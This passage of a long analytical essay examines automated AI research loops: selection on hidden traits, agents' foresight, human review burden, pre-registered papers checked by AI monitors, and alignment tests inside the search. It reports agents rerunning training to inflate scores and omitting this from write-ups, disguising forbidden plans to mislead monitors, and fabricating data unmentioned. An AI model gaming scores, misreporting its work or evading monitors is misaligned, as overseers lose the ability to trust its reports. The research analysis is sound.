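or 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. After selection with ρ at 0, the share was 34.7%. This sounds worse than it is. Average true value ended at −0.028, close to its starting point of zero, so the population had not become more harmful. More of its beliefs passed the test, and about half of those were harmful, as chance would have it. With ρ at 1, deceptive beliefs disappeared and true value rose to 0.398, about as much as the score. Both results are what the correlated-response formula predicts.

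Without mutation, stronger selection barely changed where these populations ended up, because it only used up their original variation sooner. With mutation, stronger selection did change the outcome in a version where one cluster of beliefs is deceptive but looks as good on the test as the benign cluster. Under strong selection, mutation raised the final score from 0.698 to 0.962, but true value slipped from −0.058 to −0.083 as Eicher increased the pressure.

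Eicher got the best results by combining mutation, tests that adapt to common deceptive beliefs, and an evaluator that slowly improves. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points compared with the baseline, with no significant loss of score. However, the evaluator improved because the simulation raised the correlation between signal and value, which a real developer wouldn't know how to do.

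The beliefs are also independent, their effects add up, and none is catastrophic. The simulation shows what follows if a test cannot distinguish harmful traits from good ones, but not how often real tests have this problem.

### From answers to recipes

Reinforcement learning selects among one model's answers, while a research loop selects among training recipes. A trait that rises with reward during a training run may not differ between the recipes the loop compares. For example, two optimizers might produce models that follow their graders equally closely, in which case choosing the faster optimizer would not affect that trait.

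The o3 result is most relevant to loops that alter reinforcement learning itself. If an automated researcher finds that a longer run raises the score, it will keep the longer run, and the model may follow its grader more as a result. Adding environments could have the same effect, if the prediction about variety is right. Pope expects data to affect a model's values but architectures and optimizers to hardly affect them, which amounts to a guess that r is near zero for some kinds of recipe change and not for others.

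Searches over recipes have produced side effects that nobody was selecting for. Lion's original program contained useless steps, and training runs that used GPT-5.2's winning update rules often lost the peak reward they had reached. These side effects concern code and performance, and a person could find them by reading the program or watching the whole training run, so they are weak evidence about traits such as honesty.

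Chance also matters more among recipes than among answers, because a loop keeps so few recipes. Suppose each round picks the best of 100 trials, the metric is perfectly accurate, and a side trait has a correlation of only 0.1 with merit. Selection then moves the trait by about 0.25 standard deviations per round. Chance moves it by about one standard deviation per round in either direction, though these random moves partly cancel over time.

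| Rounds | Shift due to selection | Typical shift due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 |

A change in the trait after four rounds is little evidence of what the metric favors. Even a weak correlation between the trait and the metric outweighs chance over a hundred rounds, provided that the correlation stays constant and the proposals keep varying.

To measure the effect, developers could train models with both the kept and the dropped recipes and compare them on traits that the search ignored. They would also need a control lineage that accepts changes at random. Without it, they couldn't separate selection from chance, a problem that critics also raise about the foxes. The fastest loops are poorly suited to this test because their models are too small to show traits such as keeping promises. Post-training uses models that are large enough, but Shi's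 four rounds took several weeks.

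## Whether automated researchers foresee results or only select them

Side effects build up when a loop keeps changes without anyone knowing what else they do. A researcher who could predict those effects would drop some changes before running them. Whether an automated researcher can do this depends on how much information it has when it proposes a change.

The psychologist Donald Campbell described search without any knowledge of what will work in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that all knowledge grows by producing variants and keeping those that work. In his sense, variation is blind when proposals that would succeed are no more likely to come up than those that would fail, and when a new proposal makes no use of the direction of the last one's error. Blind variation need not be random. People who look for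 a lost ring by walking a field in straight lines follow a strict order, but the order doesn't make them more likely to look in the right place early.

Proposals in a research loop range from blind to well informed. The random noise in evolution strategies is blind, and so are the random line changes in the search that found Lion. A language model's edits are better informed. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) used a model trained on programmers' saved edits to mutate programs in an evolutionary search. In one test, they put up to five bugs into a short program and counted how often a single edit repaired it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each extra bug and reached zero at five, while the language model could still repair all five at once. The model had learned what sensible edits look like, but it did not predict their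 results. A reasoned hypothesis is better informed still because it gives a cause. For example, Ning's agent noticed that the short-range attention layers were not using a fast routine.

DiscoRL's meta-gradient is hard to classify as either foresight or selection. It uses the direction of error to guide each change, but nothing in it represents why the change helps.

Campbell thought that every shortcut around blind search, including human reasoning, stores the results of earlier blind searches. This description fits language models well, because their predictions about what will work come largely from papers and code in which people recorded what had worked for them. Those predictions should therefore be most reliable on problems similar to those already recorded.

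An agent can also predict how a change will affect the score without predicting how it will affect the model's other behavior. For example, it might correctly predict that a longer reinforcement learning run will raise a benchmark score, but not that the model will also follow its grader more closely. Almost all the evidence so far is about predicting the score.

### Forecasting which idea will score better

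*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests foresight directly by giving a model descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asking which did better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found related papers. The paper suggests that models need special training for the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models with 8 billion parameters to do this, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. However, ideas on a leaderboard have usually worked well enough for someone to publish them, while forecasts in a research loop would mainly be useful for recognizing ideas that do nothing.

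Experienced researchers are not very good at foreseeing results either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents post-train small models to correct one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). For comparison, they gave 28 researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks, without a chance to revise it after seeing results. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. For three of the seven faults they worked on, no idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. The scoring was harsh, since a method got zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks.

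Forecasts don't have to be very accurate to be useful, because they take no GPU time. In the earlier example, the average proposal is one unit worse than the current recipe, and merit and measurement error both have a standard deviation of one unit. A hundred rounds of ten blind trials gain about 9 units. The agent could instead think of ten ideas for each trial and run only the one it expects to do best. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with true merit, the trials are 0.77 units better on average, and the hundred rounds gain about 72 units.

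### Choosing experiments and learning from them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures foresight less directly, by how much compute a model needs to reach a given result. The model being tested chooses and interprets experiments, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight research tasks cover subjects such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. If the best human attempt needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

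The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models have rapidly become quicker at reaching an expert's result, but not at surpassing it.

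This is the best evidence that current agents' proposals are far from blind. But a model can also save compute by trying ideas in shorter runs or reading results more carefully, without predicting them any better. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, which suits an agent that learns from each experiment.

Wen and colleagues saw how much this kind of learning matters while developing their agents for the weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose an idea scores badly because the gradients became enormous and training broke down. A search that uses only scores may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training log can find the cause, lower the learning rate and run the idea again, perhaps with a very good result. The team therefore recommends agents over evolutionary search, although this is an impression from development and they didn't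 measure the difference. An agent that repairs a failed idea is using hindsight about one trial rather than foresight, but its next proposal isn't blind, because it corrects an error.

The agents were much worse at judging ideas when they had no results to go on. Agents that worked through a large pool of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, made far less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted compute that they would otherwise have redirected after early bad results. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, which rushed them from a plan into a full training run. When they could choose their own steps, they first tested the main assumption with a quick, small experiment. Much of the agents' apparent foresight is probably fast learning from small trials.

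### Few successes and familiar ideas

Automated research loops keep few of their trials, fewer than 4% in Ning's experiments. A well-tuned recipe leaves few improvements to find, so even a good human researcher would mostly fail. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the proposals were made without foresight. Ning's agents forecast the score change for every trial, and comparing those forecasts with the results would be a better test of foresight.

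The agents' ideas also tend to be alike. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,601 methods that their agents had proposed. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, in line with a well-known earlier paper. Of those for power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. Blind proposals would have been more varied, so the agents evidently shared strong expectations from the literature, and these expectations were fairly useful. Across the ten faults, the diversity of ideas did not correlate with the score. On deception, the best agent and the best human researcher chose the same basic mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

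Expectations from the literature are less useful for finding something new. Ning's agents and Sygkounas's search mostly recombined known techniques, and the search did so even after the standard ingredients were banned. Chen and colleagues tried to force originality in two further runs by accepting only methods that a language model rated as novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Performance scores were at least as good as before. In separate audits, in which another AI invents scenarios to provoke the fault, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can evidently produce more original methods when required to, but two runs can't establish whether doing so improves results.

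### An attempt to rediscover a human method

InnovationEval, Epoch AI's October 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tests whether agents can match a discovery that was missing from their training data. The discovery is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training method developed by humans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt at a problem may produce only a reward of zero. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains that SDPO also gives the model feedback on its failure, and uses the model's predictions with that feedback as targets for its predictions without it. One failure therefore provides a target for every token instead of a single number.

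Owen and Bye gave the models no internet access and left each one to think of ideas, write the code, analyze the results and decide when to stop. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain at equal training time, and only 35% on a generous reading that doesn't adjust for training time.

Both models noted in their reasoning that rerunning nearly identical training would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. In a loop where agents receive earlier agents' write-ups, accounts like these would give later agents false expectations about what works.

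The results are weaker evidence against foresight than they first appear. SDPO is one success among many human attempts, most of them little known, and a typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of it. Knowing the method wasn't enough to match it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate run where it was given the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

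Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, which was the right idea, but gave it up after several experiments went badly, even though they were only weak evidence against it.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents made the same kind of mistake in a study that gave them no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and GPU credits to produce a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a submission. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear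 rejections.

The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the authors' own, but they soon rejected the best ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. On personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On tables, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called "a huge leap".

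A good idea can easily fail a small test. If a change improves a recipe by one unit and the test's error has a standard deviation of one unit, a single comparison wrongly rejects the change 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is three units, this happens 37% of the time.

Kirgis and colleagues also report that AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused, and they forgot instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. However, they didn't try to disguise their failures. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, unlike the models in InnovationEval, which were trying to raise a score.

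GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had many of the same problems with the question about tables. It found better data but used most of its budget within two days on one hypothesis after another, and had little left to test the most promising one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the grades were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them.

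These failures are compatible with the good results on *TasteVal*, where every experiment gets a trusted score and the model only has to decide what to try next. The agents in Kirgis's study also had to decide what would count as evidence. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues tested, which may explain some of the difference.

### When human direction helps

People could make up for some of these weaknesses by telling agents where to look, but two Anthropic studies had conflicting results on whether this helps. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a team of nine agents did much better when Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, vague starting direction.

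The directions seem to have worked by keeping the agents apart. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering, and measured their diversity by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in each family. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, six in one family and three in another give 0.92, and all nine in the same family give zero. Diversity soon collapsed among the agents without directions but held up much better among those with directions.

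Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by human researchers, one idea per run, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The guided agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, but could then change it or drop it for something clearly better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that Wen's directions were vague and Chen's were specific. A vague direction sends an agent to a different part of the problem and leaves it free to follow its results, whereas a specific idea is a single guess that the agent may abandon after a few trials. Wen's poor results with ideas written in advance support this explanation, although Claude, not people, wrote those ideas.

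The problems also differ in how much is known about solving them. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have well-known remedies, and Chen's agents could read a survey of them in every run, with or without a human idea. In a test on sycophancy, agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the survey and 20.7% without it, though each condition was run only once. If the literature already points to a good method, little is lost when all the agents choose it. In the weak-to-strong problem, the best known method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other methods.

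Chance may also have played a part, since Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. If their result holds up, it suggests that agents on an open problem need someone to divide up the work. That doesn't take much human foresight, and a program that assigned directions at random might do it about as well, though nobody has yet compared random assignment with human assignment.

### Effects outside the score

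Chen's study also has some evidence on whether agents foresee side effects. The agents knew they would fail a gate if their method clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Before training, the agent with the best method for deception said it would add special examples to preserve instruction-following. It also guarded against producing a model that contradicts everything it hears, as did the researcher with the best human idea. That researcher also proposed checking for a model that seems honest only because it no longer commits to any belief.

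The agent foresaw the damage to instruction-following but did not fully prevent it. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the winning methods for all ten faults made models worse at following instructions. The methods for deception and four other faults lowered instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the gate used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agent had a strong reason to consider this side effect because the gate tested for it, and much less reason to consider traits that no gate covered.

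Automated researchers will probably get better at predicting a change's score before they get better at predicting its other effects, because they have far more data on scores. Every trial in a research loop adds an example of a change and its score, but hardly any trials record what else the change did. Chen and colleagues suggest training one model to predict whether a method will work and another to predict rare kinds of misalignment. The second model would train on past generations of models, predicting each generation's failures from what developers knew at the time of the previous generation. But there have been few generations, and the model could learn only from failures that somebody noticed.

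Suppose agents can forecast only the score. The example is again a hundred rounds of ten trials, now with a side trait whose correlation with merit is 0.3. All figures are in standard deviations.

| | Blind proposals | Proposals chosen by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in merit per round | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Shift in the side trait per round | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Shift in the side trait per unit of merit gained | 3.7 | 0.7 |

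With foresight about the score alone, the side trait moves more than 1.5 times as far per round as it does without foresight, because selection for merit is stronger. But it moves only about a fifth as far per unit of improvement, because most of the selection no longer goes toward offsetting the harm from bad proposals. Such foresight would therefore reduce side effects if developers stopped at a fixed level of performance, but increase them if developers ran the loop for as long as before. Competition makes the longer run more likely.

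Boudry and Friederich argue that foresight makes selection less Darwinian. They are right about the score, but selection on a trait that the agent doesn't think about remains what Darwin called unconscious, even if every proposal comes with a well-argued hypothesis. Better forecasts would also make such a trait harder to notice, because the loop would run fewer bad ideas for developers to compare with the ones it kept.

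## How far people can follow and predict the search

A person who checks an agent's work may catch a side effect that the agent missed. Checking takes time, and it is easier for someone who understands why a recipe works or can predict what the next change will do. People can lose the understanding, the ability to predict, or the time, and still keep the other two. Farmers could predict that a good bull would sire good milkers long before anyone knew about genes. Nobody can fully explain DiscoRL's update rule, but anyone can try it on a new game. An engineer may be able to understand a recipe but never have time to read it.

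### The review burden

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods for correcting faults in small models. If a person spent an hour on each one, enough to read the description and look through the code but hardly enough to repeat the experiment, checking them all would take 40 working weeks. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, this would cost about $240,000, or about 25 times as much as producing the proposals. Each agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, and five agents worked on each of ten faults for at most 48 hours, so the proposals cost no more than $9,600, not counting the GPUs.

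| What the reviewer reads | Number | Working weeks, at an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Every method in Chen's ten searches | 1,601 | 40 |
| Every trial in Ning's three main runs | 1,197 | 30 |
| A random 5% of Chen's methods | 80 | 2 |
| Only the kept trials in Ning's runs | 45 | 1 |

Random samples are useful for finding common problems but often miss rare ones. If 16 of the 1,601 methods had a serious flaw, a sample of 80 would miss all of them 44% of the time.

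The kept trials are few enough for people to read, but they can arrive quickly. In the first 11 hours of Parameter Golf, the agents that Ning and colleagues ran set 16 new best scores. If the loop had stopped for an hour each time until somebody approved the change, the same work would have taken 27 hours, even with a reviewer on duty all night. In the post-training of large models, where one trial takes hours or days, an hour's wait would hardly matter. Reviewers are therefore most pressed for time in fast loops on small models, where a mistake does the least harm. A laboratory could probably have someone read every recipe change it keeps for its largest models, but somebody also has to examine how the trained model behaves, and a reviewer who sees only the kept trials can't tell which traits the selection favored.

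AI models already do much of the reading. The logs of Chen's agents were too long for the model checking them for cheating to take in at once, so software split each log into chunks. A model summarized each chunk and scored it for suspicion from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread the suspicious logs in full. This saves people a lot of time but makes them depend on the checker, and in this case the final checker was the same model that had done the research.

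### Whether the methods stay understandable

An agent that adds every trick that raises the score, and seldom removes one, could end up with a method that nobody can follow. Such a method is also harder to reuse and more likely to fit only one dataset, so Wen and colleagues checked for this in their weak-to-strong experiment. They measured complexity by having Claude rate the code and by counting lines of code and pseudocode. Complexity rose with the score early in the search, then hardly changed as the score kept rising. The agents often tested which components of a method mattered, so they had already removed most of the useless ones.

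The team found a few of the ideas "alien", including the method that trained on only half of the examples. Most of the others were simple, and the team's impression was that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. The team members are experts who were working on their own problem, and they don't report timing themselves, but their impression suggests that an hour per method is not wildly optimistic.

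Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten faults, the methods became more complex as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each method's written description for complexity from 1 to 100. Ordinary training on a single dataset scores 15 or less, and a method with six or more interacting parts spread over several stages scores above 80.

More complex methods also tended to score better, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship weakened or reversed. Much of the added complexity may therefore be unneeded code that later agents inherited along with good code. If so, developers could remove a lot of it with little compute. For a method with six parts, retraining it six times, leaving out a different part each time, would take about three GPU-hours at the scale of Chen's study.

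The two trends may differ because the agents worked for different lengths of time. Wen's nine agents averaged almost 90 hours each, while Chen's stopped after at most 48, perhaps before complexity levelled off. The ratings also covered different material, code in one case and descriptions in the other.

Both sets of ratings came from AI models judging the work of other AI models. A method that Claude finds simple may confuse a person, and a wordy description could raise a simple method's grade. Wen's line counts don't depend on Claude's judgment, but a short program can be hard to understand, since a recipe could call DiscoRL's rule in a single line. Measuring how long human researchers take to correctly explain early and late methods would give better evidence.

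### Papers written before the results

An agent that describes its method after seeing the score can make up a reason for whatever happened to work. Chen and colleagues therefore required a short paper before each trial, explaining the motivation, citing at least five earlier works, and setting out the loss, the data and the training settings. The system then froze the text under a permanent identifier and published it unchanged with the result. Medical researchers similarly register clinical trial plans in advance.

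Two AI monitors had to approve the trial before it could run. One checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions. The other compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted details needed to reproduce it. If the agent made any edit to the approved code, the monitors had to review it again, and the evaluator scored only code they had approved.

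Anyone who knows the field can follow the argument in the paper for the best deception method and look for flaws in it before any training is run. To keep the model from learning to contradict everything it is told, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one, and trained the model to correct the first and accept the second. The paper's language is difficult, though. For example, the method is named "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing".

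These checks establish that the paper describes the code, but the method may still work for a reason other than the one the paper gives. In Epoch AI's test, the models wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect. Freezing the text earlier would not have changed those effects, but it would have let readers compare what the models expected with what happened. The expectations in Chen's papers are mostly general, for example that an improvement should carry over to new questions. If frozen papers included numerical forecasts, like those Ning's agents made, they would gradually build a record of how well the agents understand their own methods.

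Agents can also write to mislead the monitor. Chen and colleagues found eight trials in which an agent had tried to do this by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods from those trials ranked in the top three for its fault.

Honest mistakes are harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. A paper that faithfully describes a mistaken method would pass both of Chen's monitors.

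### Training agents to be legible

Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes. They warn that science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest legibility training, which would teach automated researchers to produce work that people can follow.

It is hard to choose what to reward. If readers rate explanations for clarity, agents may learn to write explanations that merely sound clear. A stricter approach could reward agents when their explanations help people correctly predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. For instance, if a method works because it filters out wrong labels, a reader of that explanation should be able to predict that the method will help less when the labels are already accurate. Testing explanations this way would take a lot of human time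 and extra computing, and it might rule out some methods that work well for reasons nobody can explain.

Developers could instead read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more capable.

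### How well people predicted results before

Much of machine learning was trial and error long before agents took part, and its experts are poor forecasters, so people may have less understanding and foresight to lose than some worry. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 25 language-processing researchers compared pairs of ideas in their own specialities. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece. The majority picked the better idea in 48.9% of cases, slightly below chance. Individuals agreed with the majority about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that they shared mistaken expectations rather than guessing at random. They often favoured mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, so quick reviews may become less reliable as methods grow more complex.

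A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. The difference is only seven pairs out of 45, so chance may explain part of it. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the model got 77% right.

Newer models can forecast fairly well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models a program, its score and a proposed code change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of 269 code changes, and its forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.7. It underestimated large effects, typically predicting a change of 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was 2. The test was easier than forecasting in a mature research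 loop, because the starting programs were mediocre and half of the changes were meant to make them worse.

People may therefore get better at predicting the search by asking an AI, without understanding any better why the recipes work. The forecasts also cover only a recipe's score. Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of their agents' hacks, and many research directions they had expected to fail turned out well.

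Wen and colleagues also question how much good judgment matters in choosing what to try. For example, an elegant statistical model of which labels are correct may do worse than training a model on its own answers. If researchers define good taste only by which ideas work, they may need diverse ideas more than taste. This is a fair point about finding high scores, but it is less persuasive about safety, where someone has to decide whether a high-scoring idea should go into the recipe at all.

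### What the machines write down

Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that didn't, so other people waste time repeating the failures. Automated researchers record failures by default. Ning's team released its log of every trial for others to audit. Few human laboratories could give the training set size for everything they tried in a year, but Chen's 1,601 papers were regular enough for a simple text-matching program to extract it from 1,449 of them.

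These records help only if reviewers get all of them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a puzzle with sequences of colored shapes so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered answers. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up data, without mentioning it in the paper. A language model then judged whether the research contained a methodological flaw. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about as good as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, which still leaves a high error rate.

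A log of every idea the agents submitted can still leave out ideas they considered, as Ning and colleagues point out about their own log. If an agent thinks of ten changes and submits one, there is no record of the other nine unless someone also saves the agent's reasoning.

But the code is usually saved. Chen's system stored a copy with each result, so long after the search, developers could compare kept and dropped methods on a trait the search didn't measure. This is rarely possible with human research. Retraining all 1,601 methods at half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours.

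## Putting alignment tests into the search

Developers can test every trial for side effects during the search and let the results influence which recipes the loop keeps. This option is central to the case against comparing automated research with natural selection. Natural selection favors reproduction alone, and nobody can add a second criterion. The developers of a research loop can add one by changing the scoring code, much as a dog breeder who wants gentle dogs as well as fast ones can start choosing gentle parents.

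An automated researcher that knows about an alignment test can design its next recipe to pass it, whereas a breeder's preference for gentle dogs doesn't make mutations for gentleness more likely. The test then affects both terms of the Price equation, because it changes which trials have successors and how those successors differ from the trials they came from.

### Three places to put a test

Developers can make the test part of the score. If M is the ordinary metric and A the result of the alignment test, the loop ranks trials by

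S = M + λ · A

where λ sets how many points of M one point of A is worth. A recipe can then make up for a poor test result with a high enough M.

A gate prevents this trade by disqualifying every trial with A below some threshold. The loop then ranks the rest by M alone. Ordinary recipe searches already have gates, such as the size limit and accuracy threshold in Ning and colleagues' work.

Developers can also hold the test out, running it after the search without using it to choose between trials. This doesn't improve the recipe, but it shows them how the search affected alignment.

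Suppose an automated search picks the best of 100 training recipes. Performance and alignment each have a standard deviation of 1 across recipes, and the search measures both perfectly. Better-performing recipes tend to be slightly less aligned (a correlation of −0.3).

| Use of the test | Gain in merit | Change in the tested trait |
|---|---|---|
| Held out | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| Gate that rejects the worse half | 1.9 | +0.6 |
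| Part of the score, with equal weight | 1.5 | +1.5 |

Putting the test in the score improves the trait most but gives up two-fifths of the gain in merit. The gate gives up less of that gain but also improves the trait less. Among the trials that pass, the loop still favors those with a worse trait, because they tend to have more merit. The winner is therefore closer to the threshold than the average passing trial, which is 0.8 above the mean.

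### Ten faults in small models

The most thorough attempt to search for alignment is the study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents proposed 1,601 methods for fixing faults in small models. The study uses all three kinds of test, but alignment is the score and general ability is the gate, the reverse of their usual roles.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The rules banned training on answers from Claude or any larger model, so the agents could not copy good behavior from such a model. An earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives the best result for each fault.

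| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
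| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The last column combines three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, c is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed:

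c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares:

(c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model starts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on three benchmarks and reaches 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. It has closed 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5 of the gaps to a perfect score of 1. The geometric mean of these fractions, the cube root of their product, gives a score of 0.46. An ordinary average would give 0.52. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.2, the ordinary average would still be 0.35, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore has to improve every benchmark and gains most by working on the weakest.

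The percentages don't show which faults are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and base models differ from one fault to another.

### Tests the agents did not optimize

For each fault, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that tested the same weakness in a new setting. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection, for example, has the model use tools as an agent. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

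These benchmarks are close to the original problem by design. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and they tested only the first. Their deception result is therefore not evidence that the method would stop a model from lying when told to.

Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario to provoke the fault and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. They had used the held-out benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit, so the Petri results were less biased by selection. They report on Anthropic's blog that the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

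Most of the improvement in the audits came from the first part of the search. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods that passed the gate with a score above zero and audited four of them, using ratings where lower is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
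| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner was no safer than a method from the middle of the ranking, and the worst method made the model less safe than no training. Small models may have little room to improve, or the benchmarks may become uninformative once a method does fairly well on them. Four methods per fault are too few to tell. But if the pattern holds, a developer could stop selecting much earlier and lose little safety.

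None of these tests show whether the improvements last. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens if developers later give a model a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### One benchmark is not enough

The results depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

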